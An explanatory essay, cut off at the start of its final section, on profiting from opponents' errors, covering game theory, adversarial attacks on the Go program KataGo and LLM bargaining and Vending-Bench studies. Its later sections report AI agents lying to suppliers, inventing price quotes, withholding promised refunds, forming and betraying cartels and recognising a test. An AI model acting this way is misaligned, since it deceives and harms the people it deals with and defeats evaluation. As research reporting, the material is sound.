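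In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that a player can sometimes target errors without putting the equilibrium value at risk, by risking only what the opponent's errors have already given it. They had previously conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini. Ganzfried and Sandholm call a strategy a gift if it does worse than a best response against some equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, forfeiting is a gift, but playing rock too often is not, because it loses nothing on average against a player who picks evenly.

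The simplest version of the method keeps a running total of gifts, starting at zero. The player follows an equilibrium strategy until the total is at least the exploitability of the strategy it wants to use. Suppose the opponent forfeits a round while the player is picking evenly. The total rises to 1, which equals the exploitability of always playing paper, so the player can now play paper. If the opponent then plays rock, the total rises to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, the total falls to 0 and the player returns to picking evenly. An opponent who forfeits on purpose, as bait, still cannot push the player's expected winnings for the match below 0.

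The total counts the average payoff of the player's strategy against the opponent's move, not the points the player actually scored. If the player chooses each move with equal probability and wins five rounds in a row, the total doesn't change. A lucky run therefore doesn't increase the amount the player can safely risk.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where nobody forfeits, equilibrium play gains nothing from an opponent's errors. A player who insists on complete safety therefore has to keep choosing evenly at random, and on average wins nothing from an opponent who favours rock. Players can exploit opponents without giving up safety only in games where opponents make errors that already benefit an equilibrium player.

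In the earlier *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling let a player accept a limited expected loss, ε, and adjust the limit during play. Jeary and Turrini point out that the proof of safety for this approach holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity. Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee also covers matches of a fixed length.

Both approaches measure safety from the equilibrium value, but nobody can calculate an exact equilibrium strategy for large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programs solve a simplified game and translate the answer back. The resulting strategy is somewhat exploitable even before the program targets anyone. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts from the worst-case payoff of the program's existing strategy. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge,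 Xu and colleagues (2024) also treat real strategies as already exploitable. These guarantees are weaker because they only protect a flawed player from becoming worse.

Li and Huang let the user set a limit on exploitability instead. Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action and treats a habit as real only once the evidence is strong. It then designs a new strategy and calculates that strategy's exploitability before playing it. If it has misjudged the opponent, it may earn less, but its expected loss stays within the limit.

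Against 24 test opponents in Leduc hold'em, this program gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for enough evidence to exploit an opponent fully. A third program used the same predictions but switched at random between equilibrium play and a full best response, like the first compromise in rock-paper-scissors. Its exploitability was 13.6 times the limit. In a larger version of the game, Li and Huang's program often ran out of hands before it could confirm that an opponent had a bad habit.

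### Taking the luck out of poker results

All of these payoffs are averages, and in poker the luck of the cards can obscure a player's true average for a very long time. The match that tested Libratus, a program for two-player poker, lasted 20 days with four professionals playing in parallel (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*). The sign-flipping test used on Polymarket accounts checks whether luck could explain a result, while *AIVAT* (Burch and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that estimates the luck in each hand and subtracts it.

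Suppose a player will either win or lose 100 chips depending on the last card, and 80 percent of the possible cards are good. The player's position is worth 60 chips on average. If a good card comes, good luck has raised the result by 40 chips, so AIVAT subtracts 40. If a bad card comes, bad luck has lowered the result by 160 chips, so AIVAT adds 160. The adjusted result is 60 chips in both cases.

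This requires a value function, a rule that estimates what each position is worth. The rule doesn't need to be accurate. Suppose it wrongly values the position at 70 after a good card and −50 after a bad one. If these values average 46 when weighted by the chance of each card, AIVAT subtracts 24 after a good card and adds 96 after a bad one.

| Last card | Actual result | Adjusted, exact values | Adjusted, rough values |
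|---|---|---|---|
| Good (80%) | 100 | 60 | 76 |
| Bad (20%) | −100 | 60 | −4 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The rough values remove less of the luck but leave the average unchanged. The adjustment is the value after the card is dealt minus the average value over all the cards that could have been dealt, so it averages zero for any value function.

AIVAT makes the same kind of adjustment for a player's random choices when that player's strategy is known. It also averages over the other hands the player might have held. The opponents couldn't see the player's cards, so they would have acted the same way whichever of those hands the player held, and the likelihood of each hand can be calculated from the player's known strategy.

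Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT cut the standard deviation of results to about a third. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so reaching the same conclusion takes about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports nearly the same reduction, 68 percent, in no-limit Texas hold'em. The poker program Pluribus lost money overall when it played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, but according to Kim and Sandholm, AIVAT showed that it was playing at a superhuman level.

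The method is safe only if researchers choose the value function before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm showed this by fitting value functions to the Pluribus hands afterwards. One made all 14 players, including Pluribus, appear to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, even though poker players consider 0.1 an immense win rate and the players' results must sum to zero. With other value functions, they could produce overwhelming statistical evidence that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost.

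AIVAT relies on knowing the probability of every card. Nobody knows the exact probability that a company will report strong sales, so researchers can't remove luck from trading profits as cleanly. AIVAT also estimates a player's payoff against the actual opponents, including any gains from their mistakes. Splitting that payoff into the parts of the identity would still require knowing what an equilibrium player would have earned against the same opponents.

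### Beating a superhuman Go program without being good at Go

A program can have an excellent record and still be highly exploitable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in visits.

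Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that did no search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Giving KataGo a simple rule about when to pass completely stopped this adversary from winning.

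The team then trained a new adversary against a version of KataGo with that rule. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training it took about 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo. Against KataGo without the rule, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

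The adversary beat KataGo, which was far stronger than human professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary easily. Wang and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the adversary was exploiting a specific weakness rather than playing Go well. They needed this evidence because nobody can calculate the three parts of the identity for Go. A perfect player might also beat KataGo nearly every time, and nobody knows how much of the adversary's success it would match.

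KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Its usual opponents, including copies of itself, never tried the moves that would have revealed them. An adversary's success shows only the minimum exploitability of a program, so a failed search for weaknesses does not prove that it has none.

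The trick was real but narrow knowledge. It exploited a weakness that several Go programs share, but it was of no use against human beginners. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. With no further training, the adversary also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

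KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that led to the ring. The existing adversary almost stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it then won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a longer period of this training and two other defences. For one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each program. The table gives results at 65,536 visits per move.

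| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that lead to the ring | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used some form of the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but the programs' training did not carry over from one variation to the next. Another adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. This adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits after training with 6 percent of KataGo's compute, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

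The defences still had some effect. Protecting a program against one known attack took little compute, and finding new attacks came to take more. After the nine rounds, an adversary trained from an early starting point won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the vulnerability comes from self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that choose moves the way it does. Training against more varied opponents might work better.

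Beating a Go program through its weakness is different from outplaying it, as reports from the summer of 2026 show. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and won the second game by 4.5 points by carefully protecting that lead. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In August, Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately foolish moves. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as saying that this can work even when the human gives the program nine stones.

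### When there is no single value to measure from

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its usual payoff. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone whose choice differs from the other two loses 2 points while the others gain 1 each. If all three choose at random, nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, and everyone averages 0. But if two of them secretly agree to make the same random choice each round, the third is the odd one out half the time. That player then loses 1 point per round on average, despite still following the equilibrium strategy and making no new mistake.

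A payoff above or below 0 in this game therefore doesn't show who played well. Jeary and Turrini note that researchers still disagree about what counts as optimal play even in very small games with several players. Prediction markets have thousands of traders, so the three-part identity doesn't apply to them directly. Pluribus also played at tables of six, and the evidence that it was superhuman comes from the opponents it faced there, so it doesn't guarantee the same result against all possible opponents.

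Bargaining raises a different problem, because it has too many equilibria. In the bargain described earlier, the seller has a cost of 40 and the buyer a value of 100. Suppose each writes down a price and they trade if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. If both write 95, neither can gain by changing their own price, so this is an equilibrium. So is any other price between 40 and 100, such as 70, if both write it. A seller who gets 95 has therefore gained nothing from the buyer's error when measured from the equilibrium at 95, but 25 when measured from the one at 70.

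The payoff a player can guarantee is not a good baseline for measuring gains from error either. The buyer can always refuse to trade, so the seller can guarantee only 0. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, note that the guaranteed payoff in general-sum games can be lower than the payoff in any equilibrium. Measured from 0, even the 30 that the seller earns from a competent buyer would look like a gain from error.

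In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) deal with this by choosing a payoff that counts as fair. Their program adapts to different types of opponent, but when it finds evidence of exploitation it switches to a strategy that enforces the fair outcome. This is meant to leave the opponent with no incentive to hold the program below the fair payoff. In the 40/100 bargain, someone who considers an equal split fair would set the price at 70 and count 25 of the hurried buyer's payment as exploitation. Someone who thinks the seller deserves more for finding the item would count less, and we can't determine mathematically which of them is right.

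## When AI agents bargain, how much of the gain comes from the weaker side?

In two experiments with simulated goods, a strong AI agent gained a lot by buying from a weaker one and very little by selling to a weaker one. In a third, with real belongings, the two gains were about equal. Game theory has no single baseline for a bargain, so these experiments replace one side with a different model and measure how much the price or the other side's profit changes. If the replacement is competent, the drop in the other side's profit is what it had gained from the weaker agent's errors. Many studies of AI bargaining can't make this comparison because they pair each model only with a copy of itself.

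### A week of trading between employees' agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The answers became instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.

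Four copies of the market ran at the same time, with the same employees and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees did not know how the markets differed. Afterwards they exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

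People got Opus or Haiku at random, so those with attractive things to sell were as likely to get one as the other. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across all 782 deals in the four markets, and estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

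### What the price gap can show

The $2.45 can measure either skill or weakness, depending on whose money is counted. Suppose a Haiku agent is buying a lamp from an Opus agent. If Opus replaces Haiku as the buyer, the price falls by an average of $2.45. The seller loses what it gained from facing a weaker buyer, and the buyer's owner saves the same amount by having a better agent. An experiment with two models measures only the gap between them, so it can't show whether Haiku bargains badly or Opus bargains unusually well.

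Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimate, but the two averages cover different items. Haiku's average could be higher because Haiku agents happened to buy more expensive things from Opus sellers. For example, if ten buyers each pay $18 for something small and one of them also buys a $75 bicycle, the average price rises to about $23, although nobody has bargained any worse.

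Some of the remaining gap could still come from the buyers' weakness. The $2.45 estimate is an average over all sellers, so it would hide any tendency of Opus sellers in particular to get more from Haiku buyers. The two average prices can't separate this explanation from a difference in the items. Models were assigned to people at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. As Anthropic acknowledges, even the same-item estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

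A higher price for the same item doesn't prove that anyone made an error either. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and came down to $35. Opus did better by asking for more and letting buyers compete, and the person who got the ruby for $65 may have thought it was worth the money. A broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, between the same two people. In the published conversation for the $65 sale, Opus also represented the buyer, so the higher price did not depend on the buyer having a weaker model.

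### The losing side did not notice

After the trading, employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction ratings were slightly higher for Opus, but chance could explain the difference.

Twenty-eight people had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's purchases and sales and 11 preferred Haiku's. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could have missed a modest preference. But these people had an unusually good chance to notice a difference, because they saw their results from all four markets before answering, whereas an ordinary customer sees only one. A counterparty's satisfaction is therefore a poor test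 of whether someone has profited from its weakness.

Owners couldn't easily make up for a weaker model through their instructions. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the instruction had no significant effect, and buyers who gave it did not pay less.

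### A benchmark for supply contracts

Project Deal measured prices but not surplus, because nobody knew exactly what each item was worth to each person. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* assigned these values and ran 9,840 negotiations over wholesale contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

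The quantity determines how much surplus the deal creates, and the payment only divides it. Making one more unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so the unit is worth making as long as it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order is therefore 80 units when demand is high, which creates an expected surplus of about $2,161, and 40 units when demand is low, which creates about $961.

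Bargaining can have many equilibria, but this experiment narrows them by making delay costly. Each side has a discount factor, the fraction of its profit that survives each extra round, and both sides know both factors. A seller with a factor of 0.4 loses 60 percent of its profit by waiting one round, so it should accept a small share now.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and updates those beliefs from the offers it sees. A buyer with high demand would like to pass for one with low demand and pay less. In the equilibrium, a low-demand buyer can show its type by ordering slightly fewer than 40 units, which is too few for a high-demand buyer to find the pretence worthwhile. Rational bargainers would agree after 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98.

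The researchers grouped the models into three tiers and had each model bargain with a copy of itself.

| Tier | Example | Share of possible surplus created | Agreements that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The loss-making agreements are clear errors, since both sides had instructions never to accept a loss. In one, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about $2,161, reasoning that this left a small profit. The seller made $1,200, more than the entire surplus of $961, because the buyer's loss of about $239 went to the seller. Most of these errors came from two older models that do not reason at length before answering, GPT-4o-mini, with an error rate of 36.2 percent, and Qwen2.5-14B, with 20.0 percent. The third baseline model,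 Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 2.9 percent.

Capability mattered much less for dividing the surplus. The experimental conditions explained only about 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation and capability for 8 percent.

An impatient seller that accepts little has chosen well, as has a buyer who pays more because it really needs the item today, so patient agents' larger shares don't come from the other side's errors. The patient side may have made many of the mistakes, because it got less than its benchmark share. When the buyer was patient and the seller very impatient, the buyer's benchmark share was about 91 percent of the surplus, but the models' buyers took only 71 percent. When the positions were reversed, the buyer's benchmark share was 13 percent, but it got 40 percent.

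A model's provider predicted who captured the surplus better than the model's capability did. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When flagships from different companies bargained with each other, Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent of the surplus as a seller, GPT-5.2 kept 43 percent and Qwen3-Max kept 27 percent. Qwen3-Max is a capable model that usually found an efficient quantity, but it was a weak seller because it tended to make passive offers slightly above cost.

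### Replacing one side at a time

The study's most useful evidence on how much an agent gains from a weaker opponent is a smaller comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. It covers every pairing of the two models under the same 16 combinations of demand, patience and first proposer. Unlike in Project Deal, differences in the goods can't explain the results.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's average profit | Buyer's average profit |
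|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 |

As a seller, GPT-5.2 earned $931 from the weaker buyer and $926 from another GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 counts as a competent buyer, only $5 of the $931 came from the buyer's weakness. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 earned $824 from the weaker seller and $607 from another GPT-5.2, so $217, or about a quarter of its profit, came from the seller's weakness.

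The weaker buyer still did $45 worse than GPT-5.2 would have done in its place. The seller gained only $5 of this, and the other $40 or so was lost because the two sides agreed on less efficient contracts. A counterparty's loss can therefore be much larger than what anyone gained from it.

The table also shows that testing agents only against a weak opponent can understate the difference in their skill. As a seller, GPT-5.2 earned $154 more than GPT-5-mini when the buyer was GPT-5-mini, and $246 more when the buyer was GPT-5.2.

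Testing a model only against itself can be even more misleading. When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer earned an average of $1,405. The same buyer earned $918 when the seller was GPT-5.2 and $957 when it was Gemini 3 Pro. About a third of its original profit had depended on Qwen3-Max being a weak seller.

### Why weak sellers lose more than weak buyers

An earlier experiment with consumer goods, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found a similar imbalance. Nine models bargained over real cars, electronic devices and properties, and each faced every other model as both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price. The seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget.

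The choice of seller mattered much more than the choice of buyer. The average discount from the retail price varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Even the least successful buyer got nearly as large a discount as the best one, so most of the gain from facing GPT-3.5 required little bargaining skill.

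Zhu and colleagues also compared payments on 39 cases in which every pairing they examined reached a deal. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargaining with itself. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid about 1 to 2 percent more than this baseline, and weaker sellers received about 7 to 14 percent less.

The study describes the second figure as lost profit but calculates it from the price paid, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger. If an item cost the seller $70 and would have sold for $100, a price 14 percent lower would cut the seller's profit from $30 to $16, or by almost half. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties probably had a large influence on these percentages.

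Part of the imbalance comes from the setting. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the buyer got an average discount of only about 6 percent, so a buyer that never haggled and paid the full retail price would pay only about 6.5 percent more. A weak seller could lose much more, since it could give up its whole margin. Weak buyers might lose more in a market without a published price, which may be one reason the seller's and buyer's gains in Project Deal were so similar.

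Some buyers did pay more than the retail price, usually when their budget was 20 percent above it. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller exploited this by basing its price on that figure. The DeepSeek models and the stronger OpenAI models did not overpay in this way.

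### Do agents notice a hurried counterparty?

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found little sign that four small OpenAI models spot a hurried counterparty and charge it more. Two copies of a model bargained over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. In some versions, one side was under time pressure and had no good alternative. In one prompt, the buyer's wife kept asking him to find a house as soon as possible after they had children, and this seller was his only option.

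If pressure had its usual effect, hurried buyers would pay close to $235,000 and hurried sellers would accept close to $225,000. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had a description of the house and recent nearby sale prices.

| Side under pressure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
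| Seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |

GPT-4.1-nano settled at the buyer's limit and GPT-4o-mini at the seller's, regardless of which side was in a hurry. With o4-mini, the seller got a slightly better price when the seller was in a hurry than when the buyer was. Each model's usual way of bargaining mattered far more than the time pressure.

These results are evidence against assuming that agents exploit hurried counterparties, but they don't show that an agent would ignore pressure it knew about. In the prompts that Shah and colleagues published, only the side under pressure was told about it. The other side would have had to infer it from the conversation, and a hurried agent that bargained as usual showed few signs of it. The pressure was also just part of a story and didn't reduce the agent's payoff. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where both sides knew exactly how much delay would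 reduce each side's payoff, patience had a large effect on the split. Flagship buyers exploited very impatient sellers more successfully than baseline buyers did.

Even correct information about the other side may not help an agent. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. When the researchers gave the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither had such a list. A good bargainer would have used the list to give way on terms that mattered little to itself and ask for something valuable in return.

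The sellers understood the list, since their written reasoning identified the buyer's priorities early and accurately. They then gave the buyer what it wanted without reliably getting anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on what either side valued. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

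Newer models have a similar problem with price limits. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the side that knew both limits got the smaller share. With Claude Opus 4.7 on both sides, an uninformed buyer took 69 percent of the surplus from an informed seller, and an uninformed seller took 64 percent from an informed buyer. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 59 and 67 percent. In about two thirds of negotiations across the five models tested, the uninformed side opened with a price that the other side could not profitably accept. The uninformed side did better because it asked for more, so a large share of the surplus is not good evidence that an agent understood its counterparty.

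### The missing pairings

To separate an agent's skill from the other side's weakness, an experiment needs to test all four pairings of strong and weak agents across the two roles, bargaining over the same goods. Of the comparisons covered here, only the one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini does this, and GPT-5-mini is not a very weak model.

| Experiment | Missing comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The same item offered by Opus to an Opus buyer and a Haiku buyer chosen at random |
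| *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, outside the GPT-5 comparison | A flagship model against a baseline model |
| Zhu and colleagues, payment comparison | Two weak models against each other |
| Shah and colleagues | A hurried agent against a different model that knows about the hurry |
| Cosentino and colleagues | An informed agent against a stronger or weaker model |
| *Used Car Salesbots?*, untrained models | An informed agent against a stronger or weaker model |

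The most important missing pairing is probably the flagship against the baseline, because baseline models made almost all the loss-making agreements. If GPT-4o-mini offers to buy at a loss no matter who is selling, GPT-5.2 could profit just by accepting. If GPT-4o-mini makes such offers more often when GPT-5.2 is selling, GPT-5.2 is doing something to prompt them. The 19.2 percent error rate is consistent with both possibilities, since each baseline model bargained only with itself.

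In all these experiments, the competent counterparty is another language model. GPT-5.2 bargains better than GPT-5-mini, but it still takes longer to agree than the equilibrium predicts. The supply-contract study already includes a program that calculates the equilibrium for its benchmark. That program could be turned into a bargaining opponent, although it would need a sensible way to respond to offers that rational players would never make. The difference between a flagship's profit against GPT-4o-mini and its profit against that opponent would be a much better estimate of how much the flagship gains from its counterparty's errors.

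## What do agents do when they are scored only on their bank balance?

In the bargaining experiments, an agent could make money only by getting better terms. An agent that runs a business can also find cheaper suppliers, keep its shelves full, ignore customers who ask for refunds, or agree with a rival to raise prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives language models a simulated business and scores them only on their final bank balance. Several models have lied to suppliers, kept money they owed and fixed prices. But Andon Labs says the model with the highest balance in September 2026 never lied, and the results so far don't show whether misconduct increases balances overall.

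### A year with a vending machine

The test originally checked whether models could manage a long task. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model failed in some runs, for example because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule.

The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent looks for suppliers online, orders by email, moves the goods into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The agent owes a fee of $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

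Honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get, while others quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. Deliveries can be late, suppliers can go out of business, and customers can write at any time to demand a refund. The instructions tell the agent to maximize its profits and bank balance, and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year, so unrealized profits, such as those on unsold stock, don't count.

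In the multi-player version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so price wars are common.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average balance of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Futurism reported. Some of Claude's methods were dishonest. According to Claude World, it got a 40 percent price cut from one supplier after telling it that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also ordered from competitors. In emails quoted by Inc., it made up quotes of 50 to 80 cents for chips. It promised customers refunds that it never paid, and in its review of the year it listed "Refund Avoidance"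 as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, an agreement between sellers not to compete on price. It also sold goods at markups of 22 to 75 percent to a rival that was short of stock.

Those sales may have helped the rival too. Suppose Opus 4.6 bought a chocolate bar for $1.00 and sold it to the rival for $1.75, and the rival could resell it for $2.50. Each would make 75 cents, and the rival would have made nothing with an empty machine. If the rival was short of stock because it had forgotten to reorder, Opus 4.6's 75 cents is a gain from counterparty error, since a competent rival would not have needed the bar. But if the rival was short because a supplier had delivered late, it may have made no mistake.

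Opus 4.7 also invented quotes, and it paid none of the hundreds of refund requests it received. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and cited only real prices to suppliers, yet it made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. GPT-5.5 did take part in some price cartels.

The next Claude model behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception, but the model still sometimes fixed prices. In one run it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided the rules allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. When it refused to act unethically, its reason seemed to be avoiding the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude on the grounds that it was wrong.

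Claude Fable 5, tested in June, returned to some of the earlier conduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 finished behind both and was the only model to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

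In July, Claude Opus 5 played six Arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. All three were buying drinks at $1.50. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

A one-cent price cut can be very profitable when customers buy the cheapest drink. If three sellers in a cartel each sell 100 drinks at $2.15, each makes a $65 profit. If one of them charges $2.14 and takes all 300 sales, it makes $192 and the others make nothing. Customers save only a cent per drink, so the betrayal mostly hurts the other cartel members.

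Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation, then cut its own price too. It rejected a later price floor as a possible breach of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it also proposed dividing the products among the sellers, which might breach the same law. It offered a truce while planning to keep undercutting its rivals on the most profitable products. Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business, offering rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

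### Later models

The next round covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Models often misremember prices, and this rule avoids counting those errors as lies.

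All three lied to suppliers by this standard. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for $1.00 without success. It told a second supplier that the first charged $1.00, and the second matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices. But Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

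GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7's notes included a policy of not telling suppliers when they sent the same shipment twice. The uncharged goods and duplicate shipments are some of the clearest gains from others' errors in any of the tests, since a supplier that kept proper records would not have lost the money.

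In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about how the simulation sets demand. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since the benchmark's public description mentions failing suppliers and refund demands. But its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

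### Six ways to make the same $35

The agents' behavior in these tests falls into six groups. For each group, the table gives a real case and an invented one in which the behavior adds $35 to the balance. The invented cases use sodas that normally cost $1.35.

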